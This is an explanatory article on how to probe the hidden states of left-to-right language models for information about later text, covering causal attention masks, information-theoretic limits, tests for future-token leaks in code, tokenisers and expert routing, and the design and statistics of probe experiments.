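# Information about later text in the hidden states of left-to-right language models: how to probe for it and how to read the results

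## Hidden states, attention masks and probes

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Most models today run from left to right: they predict a word, append it to the text and predict again. The model computes long lists of numbers for each word, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify facts about the text from those numbers. Probes can recover some facts about words that come later in the text, which is surprising because left-to-right models don't use later words when computing the numbers for earlier ones. Interpreting these results requires knowing how the models compute and what a probe result can establish.

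The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it draws "all", it appends that word and computes new probabilities, giving "the" 0.77. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the same chapter comes to 27 tokens. The prefix at a given position consists of the tokens up to and including that position.

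### From words to hidden states

*Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) uses the example sentence "The lawyer questioned the judge", which we treat here as five tokens, one per word. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It first looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer) for each token and adds information about the token's position. At this stage "judge" has the same vector as in any other sentence where it is the fifth token.

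The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more depending on the model. Every layer gives every position a new vector, and that vector is the hidden state of the position after that layer. Five tokens in a 12-layer model therefore have 60 hidden states between them. In a notation close to that of Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, the hidden state at position i after layer l is

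h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The layer adds two terms to the old state. The term a(i, l) comes from attention, the only component that mixes in information from other positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The term m(i, l) comes from a small network that works on each position by itself. So anything that the state at "questioned" holds about the particular word "lawyer" got there through attention.

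Attention computes a weighted average of vectors. To update the state at "questioned", the model computes a query vector from the current state there, and a key vector and a value vector from the state at each word it may draw on. It scores each word by multiplying the query and that word's key number by number, adding up the products and dividing by a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "lawyer" and 1 for "questioned" itself. The softmax function raises e to each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total. This gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which add up to one. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, so most of the information added to "questioned" in this example comes from "lawyer". A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own learned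 way of making queries, keys and values.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token. The final state at "questioned" is therefore used to predict the word after it, which in this sentence is "the".

### The causal mask

The arithmetic of attention works for later words as well as earlier ones. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Language Modeling, Transformers* define self-attention as running in both directions and add the restriction to earlier words as a separate step. In the invented example, if "questioned" also scores 0 with the second "the" and 2 with "judge", the five weights without the restriction would be 0.05, 0.38, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.38, so "judge" would count as much as "lawyer".

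During training, a left-to-right model processes a whole text at once, and the training procedure compares its prediction at every position with the actual next token. If the state at "questioned" could draw on the words after it, the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. The causal mask prevents this by replacing the score of every later position with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The weights at "questioned" go back to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the two later words get a weight of zero.

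In the grids below, each row is a word whose state the model is updating, and each column is a word it may attend to. With the causal mask:

| | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | yes | – | – | – | – |
| **lawyer** | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| **questioned** | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| **the** | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| **judge** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

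Without it:

| | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **lawyer** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **questioned** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **the** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **judge** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Bidirectional models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, use the full grid. In a left-to-right model the mask applies at every layer, so later words cannot affect an earlier state even indirectly (the proof is in the next section). For example, the state at "questioned" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the judge", "the witness" or "nobody".

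### How a probe works

A probe is a classifier, or a regression if the property is a number, that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to the total. Other probes are small neural networks. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) stresses that the language model and the probe are trained separately. The language model learns first, from its own data. It then stays fixed while the probe learns from the model's hidden states.

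Three terms from Klafka and Ettinger describe what a probe does. The probe reads the hidden state at the probed word and predicts a property of the target word, and that property is the information type. For example, if the probed word is "questioned", the target word is "lawyer" and the information type is grammatical number, the probe predicts from the state at the verb whether the subject was "lawyer" or "lawyers". To build this probe, an experimenter writes many sentences with the same structure, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, runs them through the model, saves the state at each verb with the correct label, and trains the probe on these pairs. The verbs should be in the past tense, because the present-tense forms "questions" and "question" would reveal the subject's number.

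The test has to use sentences that the probe was not fitted on, because probes can memorise. A linear probe on states of 1,024 numbers can fit any labels on 1,000 training sentences, even labels from coin flips, as long as no state is a linear combination of the others. A perfect score on the training sentences may therefore reflect only memorisation. Klafka and Ettinger, for instance, generated 4,000 sentences for training and another 1,000 for testing.

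Accuracy, the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, is hard to interpret alone. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends first on the chance level, which is the score a probe gets when its input carries no information about the label. With two equally common labels the chance level is 50%, and with thirty it is about 3.3%. If 88% of the subjects in the data are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 88%, so Belinkov's 87.8 would be no better than chance. Scores also vary by luck: on 1,000 independent test sentences with two equally common labels, a probe that has learned nothing will score between roughly 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty.

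A score well above chance on a sound test shows that the property can be decoded from the state. A score at chance could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe was not expressive enough to extract it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### Why probes can find later words

A probe can also target a word to the right of the probed word. The mask hides "judge" from the state at "questioned", yet researchers have repeatedly reported above-chance results when probing for later text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists earlier work in which researchers recovered several upcoming tokens from single hidden states and predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had fully formulated it. They also found signs in the states of a prompt of how long the response would be and which characters a story would feature.

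A hidden state can contain information about later text without any information travelling backwards. Sion (2026) states in *Before the Choice* that the future can inform a present computation only through information that is already available. Text is full of such information. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". At "it", the referent is still unclear, and they suggest that the representation there might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. Such a state would contain information about the words to come, all of it derived from the words already there.

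A left-to-right model computes its hidden states only from the prefix, so an ideal reader of the prefix could also work out anything a state holds about later text. But the state can hold that information in a form that a simple probe picks up easily.

### Four questions in one phrase

Reports of these findings often say that a model "encodes the future". That phrase can mean at least four things, which need different evidence.

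Saying that a hidden state contains information about later text can mean that the model had access to the later words when it computed the state. We can check this without a probe by looking at how the model computes. At "questioned", BERT has access to the later word "judge", but a left-to-right model does not. If a probe seems to show otherwise, there is a mistake in the experiment or the code.

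More often the claim is that the later words, or something about them, can be predicted from the state. A probe measures this, and it can be true even if the state has no access to the later words. Imagine a test set in which half the sentences resemble "The lawyer questioned the judge" and half resemble "The warden melted the ice". A probe at the verb has to predict whether the object will be a person or a thing. It could score close to 100% just by identifying the verb, because people question people and melt things. The result would correctly show that the type of object is predictable, but it would give no reason to think that the model had computed anything about the object in advance.

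A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov attributes this to the probe and the model being trained separately, so the probe's score measures what is in the state without reference to the model's own task. Barez and colleagues note that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Sion similarly distinguishes future-directed content from the processing that constructs it and from its causal effect on the model's output. To show use, an experimenter has to change the state and observe what happens to the output.

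Lastly, someone may mean that training put the information there because it helps predict the later words. This is a claim about how the model was trained, and it can be false even if the model uses the information. Suppose the state at "questioned" carries a feature for "a person comes next in this role". That feature could help predict the very next token, by making "him" more likely than "it". It could also help two tokens on, when the model has to predict "judge". Training can favour the feature for either reason. Later positions attend to the state at "questioned", so when the model predicts "judge" poorly, training also adjusts what the model computes at "questioned". Probing the finished model will not show which reason led training to favour the feature.

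### Whose later text

The words after the probed position can come from two sources, and readers can easily overlook which one a study has used. In the first case, someone other than the model wrote them. Jurafsky and Martin describe the Shannon game, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which one player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word, learning the correct word after each guess. A model reading a newspaper article is in the guesser's position, because the article was complete before the model started reading and the model's predictions don't change it.

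In the second case, the model generates the later text itself. Each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next, so the hidden states help determine the text that the probe has to predict.

The highest score a probe can reach depends on how the later text was produced. If the model always takes its most probable token, the prefix fixes the whole continuation, and someone with the prefix and a copy of the model could predict every word of it, though a single hidden state may hold much less information. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the randomness limits the probe's accuracy. After "So long and thanks for", for example, no probe could predict the next token correctly more than 44% of the time over repeated draws, and the pair "all the" comes up in only about 34% of them. If someone else wrote the text, the limit depends on how predictable the writer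 was.

A probe's score on the same hidden state can also depend on whether the later text was written by the author or generated by the model. Suppose the prefix is "The lawyer questioned the", the author wrote "judge", and the model would have written "witness". If the probe reads "witness" from the state, its prediction is wrong when scored against the author's word but right when scored against the model's continuation. The choice of text also matters when testing whether the model uses the information in a state. Changing the state can change what the model generates, but with the author's text it can only change the probability the model assigns to the existing words.

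## What the attention mask rules out, and how to check for leaks

The causal mask prevents a hidden state from depending on any token after its own position, no matter who wrote those tokens. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions about the tokeniser and the layers that some real models and experiments violate.

### The proof, layer by layer

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write a left-to-right transformer as a chain of functions, one per layer. In our notation:

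h(i, l) = f_l( h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) )

The function f_l stands for everything layer l does. The mask limits its inputs to the previous layer's states at positions 1 to i.

Before the first layer, the vector h(i, 0) depends only on token i and its position. Suppose that after some layer, every state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The next layer computes the state at i from the states at positions 1 to i. None of those depends on a token beyond i, so the new state at i doesn't either. By induction, the state at i depends only on tokens 1 to i after every layer.

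In "The lawyer questioned the judge", the second layer computes the state at "questioned" from the first-layer states at "The", "lawyer" and "questioned". The first layer computed those states from the starting vectors of the same three words, so "judge" cannot affect the result. The masked score for "judge" adds zero to the softmax total and therefore leaves the other words' attention weights unchanged.

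A single run over a whole text therefore gives the correct states for all of its prefixes, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. An experimenter doesn't have to cut the text at every probed word and run the model again.

The proof treats the model's weights as fixed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that during training, the loss at later positions adjusts the weights that compute earlier states. But a finished model has the same weights whatever text it reads. If a famous speech was in the training data, the weights may hold its ending, and a state partway through the speech may carry that ending too, even though the state is still a function of only the words so far.

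### Two quantities of information

P is the prefix, h is a hidden state at its last position, and F is some fact about the later text. The entropy H(F) measures, in bits, how uncertain F is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

The mutual information I(h; F) is the entropy of F minus the entropy of F that remains once h is known. It measures how much someone who knows nothing else about the text would learn about F from h. This information can be large, and probes are trained to use it.

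The conditional mutual information I(h; F | P) measures how much the state would add for someone who already has the whole prefix:

I(h; F | P) = H(F | P) − H(F | P, h)

In a left-to-right model, the prefix P determines the hidden state h. Anyone with the prefix and a copy of the model could compute h, so adding h to P gives no further information about the later text F. The two terms on the right are therefore equal, and I(h; F | P) = 0.

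Neither quantity accounts for how much easier the information may be to read from the state than from the raw words. Sion therefore describes the aim of such research as finding out how a model represents and organises information already in the input.

The hidden state h can't hold more information about the later text F than the prefix P does, so I(h; F) is at most I(P; F). If an experimenter builds a test in which the prefix gives no clue to the later word, both quantities are zero and every probe should score at chance, as Klafka and Ettinger found for GPT.

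The prefix P must be the entire input up to the probed position. If the experimenter leaves out a system prompt or an earlier paragraph that the model read, the hidden state can seem to hold information about the later text that P lacks.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection of texts contains only two prefixes, "The lawyer questioned the" and "The lawyer married the", equally often. After the first, the next word is "witness" with probability 0.9. After the second, the probability is 0.1. F is whether "witness" comes next. In 1,000 texts we would expect these counts:

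| Prefix | "witness" follows | another word follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The lawyer questioned the** | 450 | 50 |
| **The lawyer married the** | 50 | 450 |

"Witness" follows in half of all texts, so the chance level is 50% and the entropy of F is one bit. A probe reads the state at the final "the". If the state distinguishes the two prefixes, the best probe predicts "witness" after "questioned the" and another word after "married the". That probe is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90%.

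Once the prefix is known, the remaining uncertainty is that of a 0.9/0.1 split:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

So I(h; F) is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. The 500 texts in one row of the table, which begin "The lawyer questioned the", all produce the same state at "the", so nothing in the state separates the 50 in which some other word follows from the other 450. The same is true of the other row, so I(h; F | P) is zero.

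I(h; F) changes from layer to layer, while I(h; F | P) stays at zero. Before the first layer, the vector at "the" is identical for both prefixes because the token and its position are the same, so I(h; F) is zero and a probe scores 50%. Attention then brings in information from "questioned" or "married", and I(h; F) can rise to at most 0.53 bits.

Knowing the ceiling can also help find errors. On 1,000 fresh test texts, chance would shift a perfect probe's score by about two percentage points either way, so a score of 97% would be a reason to look for a leak. The ceiling for natural text is unknown, so a leak there could easily be mistaken for an impressive result.

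### Greedy continuations

In greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable token, so the prefix P determines the continuation F. H(F | P) is therefore zero, and so is I(h; F | P). I(P; F) takes its maximum value, the entropy of F.

One hidden state can carry all of that only if different prefixes produce different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that they almost always do. The final state at the last token is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so for any two different prompts, the weights that make their states coincide form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation lands in this set with probability zero, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two prompts with the same state.

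So the last-token state identifies the prefix, and the prefix determines the greedy continuation. In principle, a strong enough probe could recover the whole continuation from that one state. But such a probe might have to reconstruct the prefix and then run a copy of the language model on it. Even reconstructing the prefix is hard. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues uses the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The theorem also has exceptions, such as models with quantised (coarsely rounded) weights.

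A greedy continuation is a fixed function of the prefix, so successfully decoding it is not very informative unless the probe is simple. The same is true of sampled text if the experimenter resets the random seed to the same value for every prompt.

### The shared-prefix test

The proof describes the model as designed, and the code may differ. A direct check is to run two inputs that agree up to some position and differ afterwards, then compare the hidden states over the shared part. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call the required property prefix invariance and give a version of the test that needs two runs:

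1. Make a random token sequence, and a copy of it with a different last token.
2. Run the model on both and save the states at every layer.
3. At each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs over all positions except the last.
4. Report the first layer at which the difference is above a small threshold.

In a correct model, the difference should be exactly zero, because both runs do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. In the study, it was exactly zero for the clean models at 32-bit precision, and any threshold from one millionth to one thousandth led to the same conclusions about which models leaked.

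Rounding differences appear when the two runs use different code paths. Models usually generate text with a cache that stores keys and values from earlier tokens. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 0.000185 between cached and uncached runs of a model with no leak, so they switch caching off for the shared-prefix test. The two inputs should also have the same length and be in batches of the same size, because a change of shape can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If a small difference remains, the experimenter can gradually enlarge the change to the later input and check whether the difference grows, which indicates a leak, or stays flat, which indicates rounding noise.

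Inspecting the attention mask can't replace the two-run test. The study planted 192 faults in eight public models, and mask inspection found none of them because every mask was still correct. The two-run test traced all 192 to the right layer. On a subset of 96, comparing only the models' outputs also detected every fault but couldn't locate any. Another common check, which shuffles the later tokens and looks for a change in the loss on earlier ones, detected 71 of the 96. Most of the faults it missed were single-token leaks, which didn't reach from the scored positions into the shuffled part.

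A pass can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues first tested every model on 48 tokens and found no leaks. They later found leaks in released code for two models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens. The leaks crossed chunk boundaries, so a 48-token input could not reveal them. The test text has to be longer than any chunk or window in the model. Kim and colleagues also recommend planting a known fault in each model first, to confirm that the test can detect one.

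If the test fails, the state depends on later text, and I(h; F | P) is above zero. A probe score from such states doesn't show that anything was predictable from the prefix. The fault may be in the model's code or in the experiment. For example, a script that saves the state one position too far to the right gives the probe a state that includes the next token. Running the test on the exact vectors that go into the probe catches this error too. Ordinary performance figures won't reveal a leak, because leaked text makes next-token prediction easier and lowers the training loss.

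### Tokenisers

The proof takes the tokens as given, but a tokeniser normally splits the whole text before the model runs, and later characters can affect where it splits earlier ones. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which merges frequent neighbouring pieces into longer tokens. With BPE, splitting the start of a text alone can give a different result from splitting the whole text and keeping the start, so BPE is not incremental in the sense defined in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024).

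Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give an example from a Llama 3.2 model whose tokeniser has a single token for " processing". If the text stops at "natural language processin", the tokeniser splits the last word into " process" and "in". That split never came before a "g" in training, because the tokeniser would have used the longer token. The model therefore gives "g" a probability of only 0.002, though any reader would expect it. Similarly, *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a tokeniser may keep "tokens" whole but split "tokenization" after "token". A boundary after "token" then reveals that the next letter is not "s".

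In an extreme case, the token boundary fully reveals the next character. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) constructs a toy language of As and Bs in which the tokeniser always merges two As into one token. After a single "A" token, the next token is "B" with probability 1, even though an A in the raw text can have another A after it.

This is consistent with the proof, because I(h; F | P) is still zero when P is the sequence of tokens. It can be above zero when P is only the characters, because the token boundaries carry extra information. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) proves that if we cut a BPE-tokenised text at a token boundary, the tokens before the cut are exactly what the tokeniser would produce for the shorter text. This limits the problem, since later characters affect where the boundaries fall but leave no other trace in the earlier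 tokens. In English, a boundary usually only rules out a few endings of the current word. An experimenter who compares a probe with a text-only predictor should give the predictor the tokens, so that both have access to the boundaries.

The problem is larger when the probed word and the target word share a token. Chinese has no spaces, and some tokenisers have a single token that covers both the word for "is" and the word for "a". A probe at "is" would then have to read the state of a token that already contains "a". Xu and colleagues tested seven tokenisers and found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token. For the boundaries between parts of German compounds and other words, the figure ranged from 3% to 38%. In program code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokeniser except Gemma's. Using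 only items in which the target starts in a later token than the probed one avoids the problem.

The shared-prefix test won't catch either problem if it starts from token sequences, because by then the tokeniser has already done its work.

### Routing between experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers replace the network that processes each position with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them per token. A router scores every token for every expert. The usual scheme, called token choice, sends each token to its highest-scoring experts. This routing depends only on that token's own state, so the proof still holds.

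In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues spread the work evenly by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for it, instead of having each token select its experts. A later token can therefore displace an earlier one. Suppose an expert selects two of the five tokens in "The lawyer questioned the judge", and the scores are 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It selects "lawyer" and "questioned". If the last word is "witness" instead, with a score of 0.7, the expert selects "lawyer" and "witness". The state at "questioned" changes because it loses that expert's contribution, even though the attention mask is intact. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the selection uses future tokens and may not suit text generation.

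Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate how much could leak this way by counting the possible assignments of tokens to experts. If each token uses K experts on average, and R is the share of all experts this represents, one layer's assignments can carry more than K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token. For 2 experts out of 16, this is 2 × log₂ 7, or 5.6 bits. Nine such layers give about 50 bits, more than the 15 needed to identify one token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

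Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, point out a tighter limit. Whether an expert takes a token depends only on the token's own score and that expert's cutoff score, so information about the other tokens can affect the choice only through the cutoff. With 32-bit cutoffs, the example's 16 experts and nine layers can carry at most 4,608 bits, shared among all the tokens that compete together. That is 9 bits per token if 512 tokens compete, and about 0.6 if 8,192 do.

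Training results suggest that a model exploits the leak mainly when few tokens compete. When Wang and colleagues reduced the group of competing tokens from 8,192 to 512, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, and shuffling tokens between groups removed the drop. Sun and colleagues' smallest groups had about 2,000 tokens, and the training loss was slightly higher with those than with groups of 8,000. With any group size, though, a later token can still change an earlier state.

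Sun and colleagues remove the dependence by giving each expert a fixed cutoff, a running average from earlier training batches. They found that models trained with expert choice on large groups can switch to fixed cutoffs without retraining. So the routing rule that matters for a probe experiment is the one in use when the experimenter saves the states.

The shared-prefix test can miss this leak, because changing one later token often leaves every earlier token's place unchanged. It is safer to replace all the later text, repeat the test on many inputs, and keep the other texts in the batch the same, since they may compete for places too.

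### Statistics over the whole sequence

Any step that computes a number from all positions and then uses it at each of them has a similar effect. *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP* (2022) describes a router that assigns hidden dimensions, rather than tokens, to experts. To score a dimension, the router uses that dimension's values across the whole sentence, including future tokens, and masking can't fix this as it does for attention. One of the paper's two solutions replaces the learned router with a fixed rule for dividing up the dimensions.

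Models that shorten the sequence have the same problem, and *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (2021) analyses when they leak. If a model pools every three tokens into one vector and later copies that vector back to all three positions, the first position receives information about the third token. Shifting the tokens far enough to the right before pooling prevents this, because every position in a group is then allowed to use all the tokens pooled in that group.

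The leaks in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H came from a related step. Both models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the text and have no attention mask. The code computes this summary in chunks but used the wrong axis when passing information between them, so later chunks affected earlier ones. After Kim and colleagues corrected two lines in the Nemotron-H code, the difference in the shared-prefix test fell to exactly zero.

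Experimenters can introduce the same fault after the model has run. They often centre hidden states by subtracting a mean before training a probe, and a mean taken over all the words of a text includes the later ones. Suppose one coordinate has the values 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5 at the five words of "The lawyer questioned the judge". Their mean is 3, so the centred value at "questioned" is 0. If a different last word has the value 10, the mean rises to 4 and the centred value at "questioned" becomes −1. The probe can then pick up information about the last word that the original state at "questioned" did not contain. Subtracting one fixed mean, computed over the training texts, from every state avoids the problem.

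## Building a probe test with a true chance level

In ordinary text, earlier words help predict later ones. Klafka and Ettinger built sentences without such clues, so that a probe on a left-to-right model should score at chance when it reads hidden states from before the target word. Both their design and their checks on it are worth copying, because a data set with balanced labels can still contain words that predict each other.

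### The five-word sentences

Every sentence has the structure of "The lawyer questioned the judge": a determiner, a subject noun, a verb, another determiner and an object noun. The verb is always the third word, so an experimenter can train one probe on the states of all the verbs and a separate one on the states of all the subjects. Building a task takes six steps:

1. Choose a target word and an information type. For each of the two nouns, Klafka and Ettinger test number, gender and animacy (whether the noun names a living thing). For the verb they test tense, whether it describes a change or a state, and whether it also works without an object. "Melted" does, because the ice melted if the warden melted it, but "bought" does not. This gives nine tasks, each with its own data set.
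2. Pick 100 target words and 100 words for each of the other noun and verb slots. Klafka and Ettinger take only words that every model in the study has as a single vocabulary item, so no word breaks into pieces.
3. Remove grammatical clues, such as present-tense verb forms. The tense task needs both tenses, so it has only singular subjects.
4. Combine the words into 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, with balanced labels in both sets.
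5. Run the sentences through the model and train a separate probe for each of the five positions. The main probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the model's final layer, and Klafka and Ettinger train it 50 times per position.
6. Repeat the probing with static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence.

Balancing the labels only across the full collection in step 4 would not be enough. Suppose 5,000 sentences contain exactly 2,500 of each label, and a random split puts 2,020 "animate" sentences in the training set of 4,000, leaving 480 in the test set of 1,000. A probe that has learned only which label is more common in training will always answer "animate" and score 48%.

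Removing clues can make the sentences odd. The first author checked that the sentences could plausibly occur in English text, but the animacy tasks had to include some implausible ones, such as "The car betrayed the judge". In natural text, the subject of "betrayed" is nearly always a person or a group of people. With only plausible sentences, the verb would therefore reveal the label.

The static vectors in step 6 come from GloVe, an older method that learns one vector per word from how often words occur together. The GloVe vector for "lawyers" encodes that the word is plural, so a probe reading the target word should do well. A GloVe probe reading any other word should perform at chance. If it doesn't, that word alone is a clue to the label. Klafka and Ettinger found GloVe at chance on every word except the target.

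### GPT's scores before the target word

Probes on GPT, the left-to-right model in the study, were also at chance on every word before the target. This result covers 21 combinations of task and probed word, because each target has three information types and the subject has one word before it, the verb two and the object four. The probes were also at chance on these earlier words in a harder task, which was to identify which of 30 words filled the target slot.

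Klafka and Ettinger treat these scores as a check on their data, because the causal mask guarantees such scores if the target is unrelated to the words before it.

The result therefore doesn't show that GPT fails to anticipate later words. After "The lawyer questioned the", its state may well encode that a person is more likely to come next than a thing, since GPT predicts the next word from that state. But this information wouldn't help the probe, because the objects in these sentences don't follow the patterns of ordinary English. Studying anticipation requires text in which words do predict each other, and for such text the chance level isn't a sufficient baseline.

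A weak probe is also unlikely to explain the chance scores, because the same kind of probe recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from GPT's states at the words after the subject. If these properties had predicted the object's, the probe could have used them to score above chance.

### How balanced data can fail the check

Suppose that in 60% of the sentences the subject and object agree in number, so that both are singular or both plural. A test set of 1,000 sentences could look like this:

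| | Singular object | Plural object |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular subject** | 300 | 200 |
| **Plural subject** | 200 | 300 |

Half of the objects are singular and half are plural, so counting the labels doesn't reveal a problem. But a probe at the subject can read the subject's number and give the same answer for the object. It will be right in 600 of the 1,000 sentences (60%), although the model has not yet seen the object. The subject's number carries only 0.029 bits of information about the object's number, so even a very weak correlation is enough to produce a score that looks like a meaningful result.

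Such a connection can arise easily. Sentences collected from real text will have whatever connections the text contains, and an experimenter who generates sentences may create a connection by deleting the implausible ones.

A GloVe probe would also reveal this problem, scoring 60% at the subject, because the vector for "lawyers" contains the word's grammatical number. But each GloVe vector represents a single word, so the probe can miss clues that depend on two words together. Suppose a bug in the generator makes the object match the subject's number after half of the verbs and differ from it after the other half. Neither the subject nor the verb alone then predicts the object's number, so a GloVe probe scores 50% at either word. GPT's state at the verb can contain information about both words, and a probe that combines the two could score close to 100%.

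GloVe is even less informative at the second "the" because its vector for that word is always the same, so the probe has to give every sentence the same answer. GPT's state there can contain information from all four words so far. For object tasks, the left-to-right model's score at this position is therefore the most thorough check on the data, and GloVe can help find which word causes a problem.

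The remedy is to balance combinations of properties as well as single labels. In the number example, the generator should produce 250 sentences for each of the four combinations in the table. To rule out the bug with the verbs, it should also balance the four combinations within each group of verbs. With 100 verbs and 1,000 test sentences, exact balance for every verb is hard, but drawing each word independently of the others balances the combinations on average.

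### Sampling error

A probe that has learned nothing will rarely score exactly 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy score, where s is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of independent test items:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For 1,000 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. The 60% accuracy in the number example is more than six standard errors above chance, so it is very unlikely to be luck. In the 30-way task, the expected score is 3.3%, and the standard error for 1,000 items is about 0.6 points. A score of 5% would also be unlikely to be luck, even though it would look small on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

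Scores on small test sets must be much higher to beat chance. With 200 items and two labels, a score must exceed 56% to beat chance at the 5% significance level, according to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, a study of brain recordings. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, also from neuroscience, cites a demonstration that classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on small two-class data sets whose labels carry no information.

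Testing more positions also raises the score needed to beat chance. With 1,000 items, a single score must exceed about 52.6% to beat chance at the 5% level. If 21 independent scores are all truly at chance, at least one will pass this threshold about two times in three. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for 21 tests to about 54.5%. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* applies this correction to 14 tests with 300 trials each, which raises the number of correct trials needed from 167 to 175.

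### Words that appear in several sentences

The standard error formula assumes that the test sentences are independent, but with 100 subjects and 1,000 test sentences, each subject appears in about ten of them. How this repetition affects the noise depends on how the generator pairs the words.

The formula holds if a new object is drawn independently for every sentence. A probe at the subject still gives the same answer for all ten sentences about the lawyer, because the words "The lawyer" produce the same state each time, but whether that answer is right for one sentence doesn't affect whether it is right for the others.

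Now suppose each subject always appears with the same object and only the verb changes. The probe still gives all ten sentences about the lawyer the same answer, but they also share the same correct label, so it gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The test set effectively contains 100 items, so the standard error is 5 points.

Most data sets with repeated words will lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the average number of sentences that share a word, and ρ is the correlation between being right on one of them and being right on another. The variance of the score grows by this factor, and the standard error grows by its square root. For 1,000 sentences in groups of ten:

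| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Standard error | 95% of chance scores fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 points | 46.9–53.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 points | 45.7–54.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 points | 42.7–57.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 points | 40.2–59.8% |

An experimenter can estimate the standard error from the data with Miller's clustered formula, which accounts for how scores in the same group vary together. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The formula needs enough groups to be reliable, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this family of formulas for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items.

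### Sharing words between training and test

Fixed word pairs are a worse problem than noise if the same pairs occur in training and test. With 4,000 training sentences and 100 subjects, each subject appears about 40 times. If the subject "lawyer" always comes with the object "judge", the probe can memorise the label that goes with "lawyer" and score 100% before the object appears.

When the aim is to check the data, it helps to use the same words in the training and test sets, because the probe can then detect links between particular words. If the test set had entirely new subjects and objects, the probe couldn't use the word pairs it had memorised, and only general patterns such as number agreement would show up.

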